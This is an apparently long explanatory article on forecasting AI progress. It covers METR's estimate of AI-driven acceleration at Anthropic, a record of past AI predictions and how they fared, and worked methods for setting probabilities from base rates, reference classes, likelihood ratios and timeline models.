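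METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, with a guess of about 80%, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview can therefore be right even if AI was causing most of the acceleration by October. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude can match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals.

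By then, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. With the two values of e above, this implies that progress was 1.6 or 2.7 times as fast, which puts one figure below METR's estimate and the other above it. This is only a rough consistency check, because METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

The result surprised many people who followed the subject closely. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

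### Why two indexes can disagree

Epoch's public index still looked linear in September. If the rate for public models had doubled in October 2025, Fable 5 should have been about nine points above the old line in June, although a line fitted to all the data would also have risen, narrowing the gap. It was half a point above. This is strong evidence against a doubling across the field, but a 1.4-fold speed-up would have added only about four points, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

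That is also the figure METR got when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For Anthropic's models alone, estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tuned their models more closely to the tests. An error in the earlier rate can greatly change the estimated speed-up. If, to use invented numbers, Anthropic's models now gain 27 points a year, that is a 1.9-fold speed-up from an earlier rate of 14, but only a 1.4-fold speed-up from a rate of 19.

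The indexes also include different tests. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's gives more weight to coding and independent work, while mathematics counts for more at the top of Epoch's. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models do better at software engineering than their overall scores suggest. An index with more coding tests would rise faster if Anthropic was making most of its gains in coding. Lewis's *General capability* (2026) makes the more basic objection that no scale of AI ability has equal units, so "twice as fast" on one index need not mean twice as fast on another.

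The two results can both be right despite these differences. Epoch tracks the best public model from any company, while METR studied only Anthropic and could see models that nobody outside the company had used. Epoch's figures are therefore more useful for forecasting what products customers will have, and METR's for forecasting what Anthropic can do internally.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's later tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They conclude that abilities useful for AI research are improving quickly but becoming harder to measure. The tests do not settle whether the trend is steady or accelerating, because progress could be rapid in either case.

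### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

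Readers can therefore examine the 1.9-fold rise in the index, but they have to trust METR on much of the rest, including the share it attributes to AI. The hidden evidence does not necessarily make a stronger case. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

The edited public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives a substantially different impression of how much AI speeds up research than the private version does. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speedup as significant, but not yet a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. It said the public report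 "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Explanations written within weeks

Most of the explanations from April were reasonable, and the data could not yet distinguish between them. They could also all be true together, since Anthropic could have been catching up, training a larger model and benefiting from a human discovery. An early explanation is more useful if it comes with a prediction, as several of Todd's did, because readers can later check it. But some of the checks did not work. The time horizon could no longer be measured just when forecasters needed it, and the first new model,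 Opus 4.7, was a poor test of whether the jump would last.

Calling Mythos Preview an outlier also left open whether Anthropic's progress was speeding up. Forecasters who called it an outlier were mostly right about public models over the next five months. Those who also concluded that Anthropic's pace was unchanged were probably wrong, but they could not have known that from public scores. When a company keeps its best models private, forecasters should expect to wait months for good evidence and keep several explanations open until then.

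There is little evidence that Mythos Preview marked the moment when AI began to accelerate its own development, although it became tempting to describe it that way after November. Anthropic credited people with the gains it could identify, and METR thought that AI's contribution had grown mostly later. Someone who explained the jump this way in April would now seem to have had foresight, but the best evidence for that explanation came from models that Anthropic had not finished training at the time.

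## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Another way to judge a forecast about AI is to check how earlier ones turned out. The best-known early forecasts were too optimistic, and most of the recent ones that anyone has scored were too cautious. This record has weaknesses, since people remember early forecasts selectively and nearly all the scored ones cover the same few years.

### Has AI always been overhyped?

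People often argue that AI researchers' promises should be discounted because researchers have repeatedly promised too much. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, examined this argument by tracing many well-known predictions to their original sources.

He found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, give or take ten years. Some early researchers were optimistic because they believed that chess drew on the core of human intelligence, so a program that mastered chess would be close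 to mastering everything else. Computers did master chess, but this did not lead to mastery of everything else.

But some of the famous quotations are misleading. Simon's remark about machines doing any human work within twenty years, which Muehlhauser dates to 1960, comes from a passage arguing that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article contains many other errors.

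A survey from 1972 is better evidence of what the field believed. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. By 2022, no system had matched adults in all abilities, so more than half of the respondents were too optimistic, though far less so than the quotations suggest.

The second boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems for business. Muehlhauser reports that a search for individual forecasts found only three published predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984, near the boom's peak, to warn colleagues against raising expectations too high. So the claim that experts have repeatedly predicted human-level AI too early rests largely on one episode, which is too little to establish a base rate. The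 search found 65 forecasts in all, and about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser advises against drawing strong conclusions from these forecasts.

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser judges that he was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote as if his criticisms applied to every digital computer, when they applied only to programs built from hand-written symbols and rules. A reader who took his wording literally would have been right about the next twenty years but would not have expected deep learning to succeed. Muehlhauser admits he cannot know whether he would have found Dreyfus persuasive in 1965.

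### Extrapolating from experts' memories

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a method that relies on what experts know about the past instead of what they expect. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, asked people with twenty years in a subfield of AI how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. If progress continues at the same speed,

years left = years worked / fraction covered − years worked

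Hanson's own guess for the work he knew best was 5 to 10%, which implies

20/0.10 − 20 = 180 years

20/0.05 − 20 = 380 years

Robin Hanson asked AI researchers to judge progress in their field as it was defined twenty years earlier, a sensible guard against counting only the areas that had flourished. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. He kept collecting answers until 2017.

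| Subfield | Year asked | Covered in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language (Claire Cardie) | 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Language (Henry Kautz) | 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Robotic grasping (Aaron Dollar) | 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Explanations people can understand (Thore Husfeldt) | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculated a median date of 2392 from about 15 such answers. Robots still handle objects more clumsily than people do, so the estimate for grasping may yet look reasonable. But the method failed badly for language and explanation. Within ten years of the last answer, language models were writing essays, software and proofs on request, and explaining them in plain English.

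The experts may have described the past accurately. The error was in assuming that progress would continue at a constant speed. Hanson made that assumption in August 2012, shortly before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Kautz had already noticed faster progress in language over the previous five years, but the formula didn't account for changes in speed.

AI Impacts put a similar question to machine learning researchers in 2016, without requiring twenty years of experience. The median answer implied human-level AI 36 years after 2020, about a tenth of the wait that Hanson's experts implied. Experience made a large difference:

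| Time in the subfield | Respondents | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

A likely reason is that the veterans averaged the boom with the slow years before it, while newcomers had seen only the boom. The newcomers' figure now looks closer to the truth, but that doesn't show that extrapolating from a short period is reliable. Researchers who joined the field during the expert-systems boom would have overestimated later progress by doing the same.

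### Surveys that ask for a date

Since 2016, AI Impacts has also asked researchers when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts instead asked some people when machines could fully automate every occupation.

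| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of automating all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date in the last column should therefore never be later than the date in the column before it, but in 2024 it was 56 years later. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers behind the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The wording of the question changes the answer by much more than eight years of progress did, because the HLMI date had moved only 19 years from the 2016 survey's date of 2061.

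Forecasters also tend to revise their dates after events. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that another team resurveyed people in 2019 who had answered in 2016, and their combined date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved from 2062 to 2076. GPT-3 came out the following year. The largest shift toward earlier dates was 12 years, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT was released in that interval.

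It is too early to tell how accurate these dates are. The people who answered may also have lacked the most relevant information. Only 10% of those invited to the 2024 survey replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

### Scored forecasts of test results

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI tests, including MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. At the time, the best model solved about 7% of the problems. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. Progress was also faster than they expected on a test of general knowledge, but slower on a test of whether models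 could recognize images that had been deliberately altered to fool them.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people. About half were subject experts, and the rest were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests, mostly about world politics. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in 2025, with 35 points out of 42.

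A survey of readers of the AI Digest, a newsletter and website, produced much more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's predictions of how well AI systems would do on five tests by the end of 2025.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
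| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were close for two tests, too low for two and too high for one. Forecasters who explained their low estimates for Cybench often said that the test was hard, or that companies would avoid publishing alarming scores, instead of extending the existing trend. The respondents were mostly junior and unusually enthusiastic, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. But those who expected it by 2030 were no more accurate than the others at predicting the next year's scores.

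The Forecasting Research Institute began a standing panel of experts in June 2025. Its members spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Their early forecasts were nevertheless too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, a level that models reached in April. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

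Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The trend that METR published in March 2025 fell short partly for the same reason. Todd also thought about scores in the wrong units. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% in one year keeps doubling and reaches 32% after three more years, while adding two points a year gives only 10%. Doubling can't continue near the top of the scale, but adding points misses most of the rise.

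### When AI would solve a famous problem

Several groups had forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. The usual examples are the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

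| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
| Most optimistic quarter of the expert panel | 2025 | At least 81% by 2040 |
| Most pessimistic quarter of the expert panel | 2025 | At most 30% by 2040 |
| Todd | August 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |

The researchers expected to wait about thirty years, and the wait was less than two. The figures for the panel come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), and they show how little the experts agreed. Even the optimists may not have expected a solution so soon. If the chance is the same every year, an 81% chance over 15 years works out at

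1 − 0.19^(1/15) ≈ 10% a year

and a 30% chance at about 2% a year.

Todd had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new insight. The theory was reasonable, but it led him to give too little weight to rising test scores. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt may have been lucky, since so many people make predictions.

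### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described in detail how AI might automate coding and then develop into superintelligence during 2027. They chose 2027 because it seemed the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario contains more checkable numbers than most forecasts.

Some of the people who wrote the AI 2027 scenario later graded its predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concluded that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model actually reached only 74.5%.

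Their method turns a pace into new dates by stretching the calendar. The scenario's critical year starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33 months, so at 65% of the pace

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or late 2027

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

The estimated pace depends on how one averages the predictions. The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. The median of the individual predictions was 84%, because seven of the 15 were about compute, which grew mostly on schedule. Progress on the time horizon was on pace or about a third too slow, depending on whether one compares it with the forecasters' model or with their published graph, which contained an error.

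Later gradings were more favourable. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, such a speed-up had a less than 4% chance under the most aggressive of their own forecasting models.

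The forecasters' own dates also shifted, moving later during 2025 and then earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In that update, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. To their credit, these forecasters published their reasons and changed their minds when the data changed. But a reader would have judged the scenario much too fast in February and might have judged it too slow in November. The most important forecast, of superintelligence, can't be checked yet.

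### Effects outside the tests

Forecasts of what AI would do to jobs, companies and public opinion have a different pattern of errors. In the best-known miss, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton had reasoned from real, rapid progress in image recognition, but reading scans is only one part of a radiologist's job, and hospitals will need radiologists until machines can do the other parts too.

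AI Forecast Ledger lists three more misses by heads of AI companies: that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that agents would join the workforce that year, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The forecast about code was wrong for the world's programmers but roughly right, a little late, for one AI company. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's coding product as saying in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Shopping agents did worse, and a purchasing tool that OpenAI tried out with Walmart had disappointing results.

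Forecasters underestimated revenue growth. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning at a combined yearly rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, which explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Superforecasters later predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

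The same people overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Todd points out that most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

These results are compatible because a company can earn a great deal from software that helps people with parts of their work long before that software can do any whole job. Forecasts that depended on AI doing tasks came true early, while those that depended on it doing whole occupations came true late or not at all. Confusion between tasks and occupations also affected the survey answers.

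### Did history, trends or theory do better?

Simple extrapolation was the best way to predict test scores a year ahead. Forecasters who discounted a trend because a test looked hard, or because an earlier, slower trend might return, usually did worse. But extrapolation failed when the speed of progress changed, and it was little help with questions that no existing measure covered, such as when a model would prove a famous theorem.

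Reasoning from long histories has done badly since 2012. Hanson's method put human-level AI centuries away because it averaged over two slow decades. Most recent forecasts were too low, so discounting them because of past hype would have made them worse. Theories have a mixed record. The idea that chess was the key to intelligence misled the field's founders, while Dreyfus's criticism of their methods held up. The theory behind *AI 2027*, that AI would speed up its own development, now looks right in direction, though its supporters misjudged the timing.

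Todd compares groups of forecasters and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most over 18 months, experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. The leaders' record doesn't show that they reasoned better, because they could see unreleased models. They also have a commercial reason to sound optimistic, and that optimism would have produced large errors in a period of slower progress.

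The samples are also effectively smaller than the number of questions suggests, because many answers depend on the same trend. Suppose ten questions all have high answers if the fast trend continues and low ones if it stops. A forecaster who expects it to continue will get all ten right or all ten wrong, so a perfect score is about as informative as one correct guess. Most of the scored forecasts of 2025 and 2026 are correlated in this way. They cover a period in which progress sped up, which favours the most optimistic forecasters, whatever their reasons.

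Collections of graded predictions have other problems. AI Forecast Ledger records the most prominent claims, which are probably more extreme than most, and only five of them had been resolved by August 2026. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts since 2018, but the grades are self-assigned. A 48% hit rate would be impressive if the predictions were surprising and poor if they were safe, and the count doesn't show which they were. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one wrong and four still undecided.

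Long-range forecasts are the hardest to judge. Almost every forecast with a clear score covered less than five years, while the older and longer ones come from a few surveys and from a few people whose predictions happened to survive. A fair comparison of methods would require forecasters to state their method in advance and answer the same questions, over a period that includes both a slowdown and a boom.

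## Setting a probability from all the evidence

After checking a history, a forecaster still has to decide how much it should change the forecast. Putting a number on each step makes the size of that change easier to see, even when some of the numbers are guesses. Suppose the question is whether a capability jump will happen within the next year.

### The starting rate

AI Impacts' count of past technologies gives a rate of about 0.1% a year for jumps worth at least a century of earlier progress, so the chance of one next year is about 0.1%.

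The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a far higher figure. Epoch AI's data begin in March 2022, and the four years that follow contain one break in the trend, around the arrival of reasoning models. Dividing one event by four years gives a rate of 0.25 a year. But the same method would give a rate of zero after four quiet years, which is much too confident. A common remedy is to add half an event to the count:

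rate = (1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.375 a year

chance of at least one break next year = 1 − e^(−0.375) ≈ 31%

The second line assumes that breaks arrive independently and at a constant rate. Also counting the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic gives two events in four years, a rate of 0.625 per year, and a 46% chance of at least one break within a year.

The estimates of 0.1% and 31% are compatible because they cover different kinds of change. The 0.1% is for jumps worth a hundred years of progress, and the 31% is for changes in the speed of a trend, such as the 2024 break, whose sudden part was worth only about nine months. The second event is different again because it appears in Anthropic's own index, which includes unreleased models, but not in Epoch's public one. The forecaster therefore has to define "a jump" more exactly, for example as "a change in the speed of Epoch's public index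 at least as large as the one in 2024". The relevant estimate for that question is 31%.

The estimate is still weak because it rests on only one event. On the same assumptions, a 90% interval for the true chance runs from about 4% to 62%. Adding a whole event instead of half would raise the estimate from 31% to 39%.

### Choosing and mixing reference classes

The most relevant reference class often has the worst data. Davidson (2021) faced this problem in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* when estimating the chance that a year of research would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He used four reference classes to estimate the chance of success in the first year of trying.

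| Reference class | Chance in the first year | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

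Davidson had the best data on the conjectures, which he thought least like AGI. For the most relevant class he had 11 examples, all successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. He tried to correct for the lack of failures in the cautious estimate. He considered each of these arguments fairly weak, and settled on about 1/300 by judgement instead of a formula.

When several classes count the same kind of event, a forecaster can average them, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. For example, someone might treat AlexNet and the break of 2024 as two changes of speed in the 16 years since the first ImageNet contest. That gives a rate of 2.5/16 and a chance of about 14%. With illustrative weights of three-quarters on the ECI record and one-quarter on this longer one, the combined chance is 27%. The longer record is flawed, though, because it joins two unrelated measures at events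 that somebody picked for being famous. Averaging the ECI record's 31% with the 0.1% for century-sized jumps would be worse, since the result would not be the probability of any particular event.

Grace's findings also suggest grouping technologies by whether their trends keep a consistent shape. All ten trends that kept changing between a straight line and an exponential curve had at least one jump, while trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. Four years of ECI data is too little to tell which group AI belongs to.

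### How much the history changes the odds

Now the forecaster can bring in the history. Suppose there are two explanations of deep learning's success: it was robust (inevitable) or it was lucky (contingent). The effect of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

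The usual story of cheap chips, a large dataset and an old learning method has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Historians could almost certainly tell it if the success was robust. They could probably also tell it if the success was lucky, because even a lucky success needs chips, data and a method. For illustration, if these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the ratio is 1.125, and a forecaster who began with even odds should move only from 50% to 53% in favour of "robust".

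The even odds should already account for deep learning's success. That success is evidence of robustness, because deep learning was more likely to work if it was robust than if it needed luck. But a forecaster who has already counted this evidence shouldn't count it again when reading a book about it.

Several teams succeeded with deep networks at about the same time. This evidence distinguishes the two explanations better, because it is much more likely if the success was robust. If we assume for illustration that it is three times as probable under "robust", the combined ratio is 1.125 × 3, or about 3.4, and the probability of "robust" rises to 77%.

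Multiplying ratios like this is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. The early successes in speech recognition came partly from students of the same Toronto group, so counting them as a second factor of three would raise the probability to 91% without justification.

### From 2012 to next year

A belief about 2012 affects the forecast only if jumps are more likely under one explanation than under the other. Suppose the chance of a jump next year is 40% if deep learning's success was robust and 20% if it was lucky (both illustrative). The forecast is then the average of the two, weighted by how probable each explanation is:

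before the history: 0.50 × 40% + 0.50 × 20% = 30%

after the usual story: 0.53 × 40% + 0.47 × 20% ≈ 31%

after the independent successes too: 0.77 × 40% + 0.23 × 20% ≈ 35%

The forecast should match the starting rate before the history is considered, so the 40% and 20% were chosen to average 30% at even odds. All the evidence about 2012 then adds about five percentage points, and complete certainty that the success was robust would add only ten.

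The history would matter more with other inputs. Every figure in this table is illustrative.

| Change to the example | Before the history | After the history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 35% |
| Independent successes are 10 times as likely under "robust", not 3 | 30% | 38% |
| Chances of a jump are 55% and 5%, not 40% and 20% | 30% | 44% |
| Both of these changes | 30% | 51% |
| Chances of a jump are 20% and 40%, the other way round | 30% | 25% |

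The gap between the two chances of a jump affects the final probability more than the strength of the evidence does, yet people who argue from history usually focus on the evidence and say little about the gap.

The last row describes a serious possibility. Progress might be smooth if many routes lead to success and many teams are following them, because somebody is always close behind the leader, but it might come in bursts if success depends on rare accidents. On that view, evidence that deep learning was robust is a reason to expect fewer jumps. A forecaster who cites the history in support of a jump needs to explain why robustness would make jumps more likely, for example because fast-growing resources keep making new methods practical.

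### Are the enabling factors still growing?

The starting rate assumed that next year will be like the last four. During those years compute grew very fast, and if breaks depend on that growth, it would be better to count them per doubling of compute than per year. Suppose that training compute grew fourfold a year (illustrative), or eight doublings in four years:

breaks per doubling = 1.5 / 8 ≈ 0.19

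| Growth in compute next year (illustrative) | Chance of a break |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Twofold | 17% |
| Fourfold | 31% |
| Tenfold | 46% |

The 0% is too low, because a new idea could cause a break without any growth in compute, and greater use of compute was only one possible cause of the 2024 break. But anyone who bases a forecast on continued growth in the ingredients of 2012 should lower the forecast if that growth stops, and this method shows roughly by how much.

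### Semi-informative priors

Davidson uses the same two ideas, a small invented count and a choice of what to count, to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. His method treats each year of research as a trial that could have produced AGI. If the chance in the first trial is 1/N, then after n failures

chance in the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

where v is the number of "virtual successes". This is an imaginary count that determines how quickly failures reduce the estimate, and Davidson prefers values between a half and one.

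Laplace's rule of succession is the case in which N is 2 and v is 1. After 64 years without AGI, from 1956 to 2020, it gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But it also implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. With time measured in months instead of years, the ten-year figure would be 99%.

To fix this, Davidson takes the first-trial chance from reference classes, so he calls the result a "semi-informative" prior. A prior is an estimate made before considering more specific evidence. With N at 300 and v at 1, the chance for the next year falls to 1/364 and the chance by 2036 to about 4%. Counting trials by researchers' work instead of calendar years raises the chance by 2036 to 8%, and counting them by growth in compute raises it to 15%, because both were growing quickly. He then averaged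 these versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and got a central estimate of 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

He also adjusted the weights by how well each version had predicted the lack of AGI so far. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives equal weight to versions with first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. By 2020 the weights should be about 7%, 36% and 56%, because the most optimistic version made 64 years of failure very unlikely. The adjustment lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

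This method is most useful for showing how little we can conclude from a long history of failure, which people sometimes cite as evidence that AGI must be far away. In Davidson's framework, an estimate far below 5% has to come mainly from believing, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

A serious weakness of Davidson's method is that it uses only the fact that AGI has not arrived, and ignores how close AI has come. He calculated that another five years without AGI, to 2025, would lower his estimate from 8.0% to 4.6%, but AI improved faster than most forecasters expected in those years. The method gives a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about current AI systems, but a poor final forecast for anyone familiar with them.

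One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the method, called the method "useless" because there is no clear-cut first trial to which a sensible probability could be assigned. Davidson answers a similar objection in his report by treating the trials as a convenience. The same formulas describe a spread of beliefs about how much total time, research or compute AGI will need, and people can hold such beliefs without believing in separate trials. This answers the complaint about trials, but it is still difficult to justify choosing 1/300 over 1/100.

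### The AI Futures Project's model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group that published the AI 2027 scenario, takes nearly the opposite approach and models the process in detail. It extends METR's trend in time horizons to the point at which an AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and for AI speeding up research. A later stage covers "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The model runs many simulations with different inputs to produce a range of dates. Only some inputs come from data, and the group, AI Futures Project, describes the others as intuitive guesses.

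The group later made a much simpler version, which shows which guesses matter. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady pace. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, as AI Futures Project reported:

doublings needed = log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2

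time needed = 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months, or about May 2028

The current uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest possible value, and using it would move the date to spring 2030.

Simple models are also a useful check on complicated ones. The full AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. The model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight, and its median date for automating over 99% of AI research was late 2032. Its designer concluded that existing trends would probably lead to extremely powerful AI even without full automation of coding, which the larger model's fastest forecasts depend on.

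### Combining models and allowing for mistakes

By August the group had three ways to estimate the arrival date of the Automated Coder, based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue. Each forecaster weighted the three methods and combined their results. The combined range covers the uncertainty within each method and also the disagreement between them, which a single model can't cover.

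The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. This agreement deserves some weight, but less than agreement among three independent forecasts would, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and the methods shared most of their underlying model. The group admitted it might have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results first.

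Forecasters also adjust for what their models leave out. In December 2025 the model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved the late end of his range from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions. In August Halstead thought the model's probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and cut them to 60% and 80%.

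Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a speed-up that was very unlikely under Lifland and colleagues' model. They responded by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's figures. This is an extreme form of the likelihood-ratio method, since it gives all other simulations a weight of zero. In the remaining simulations, the median date for an AI that could replace all human researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

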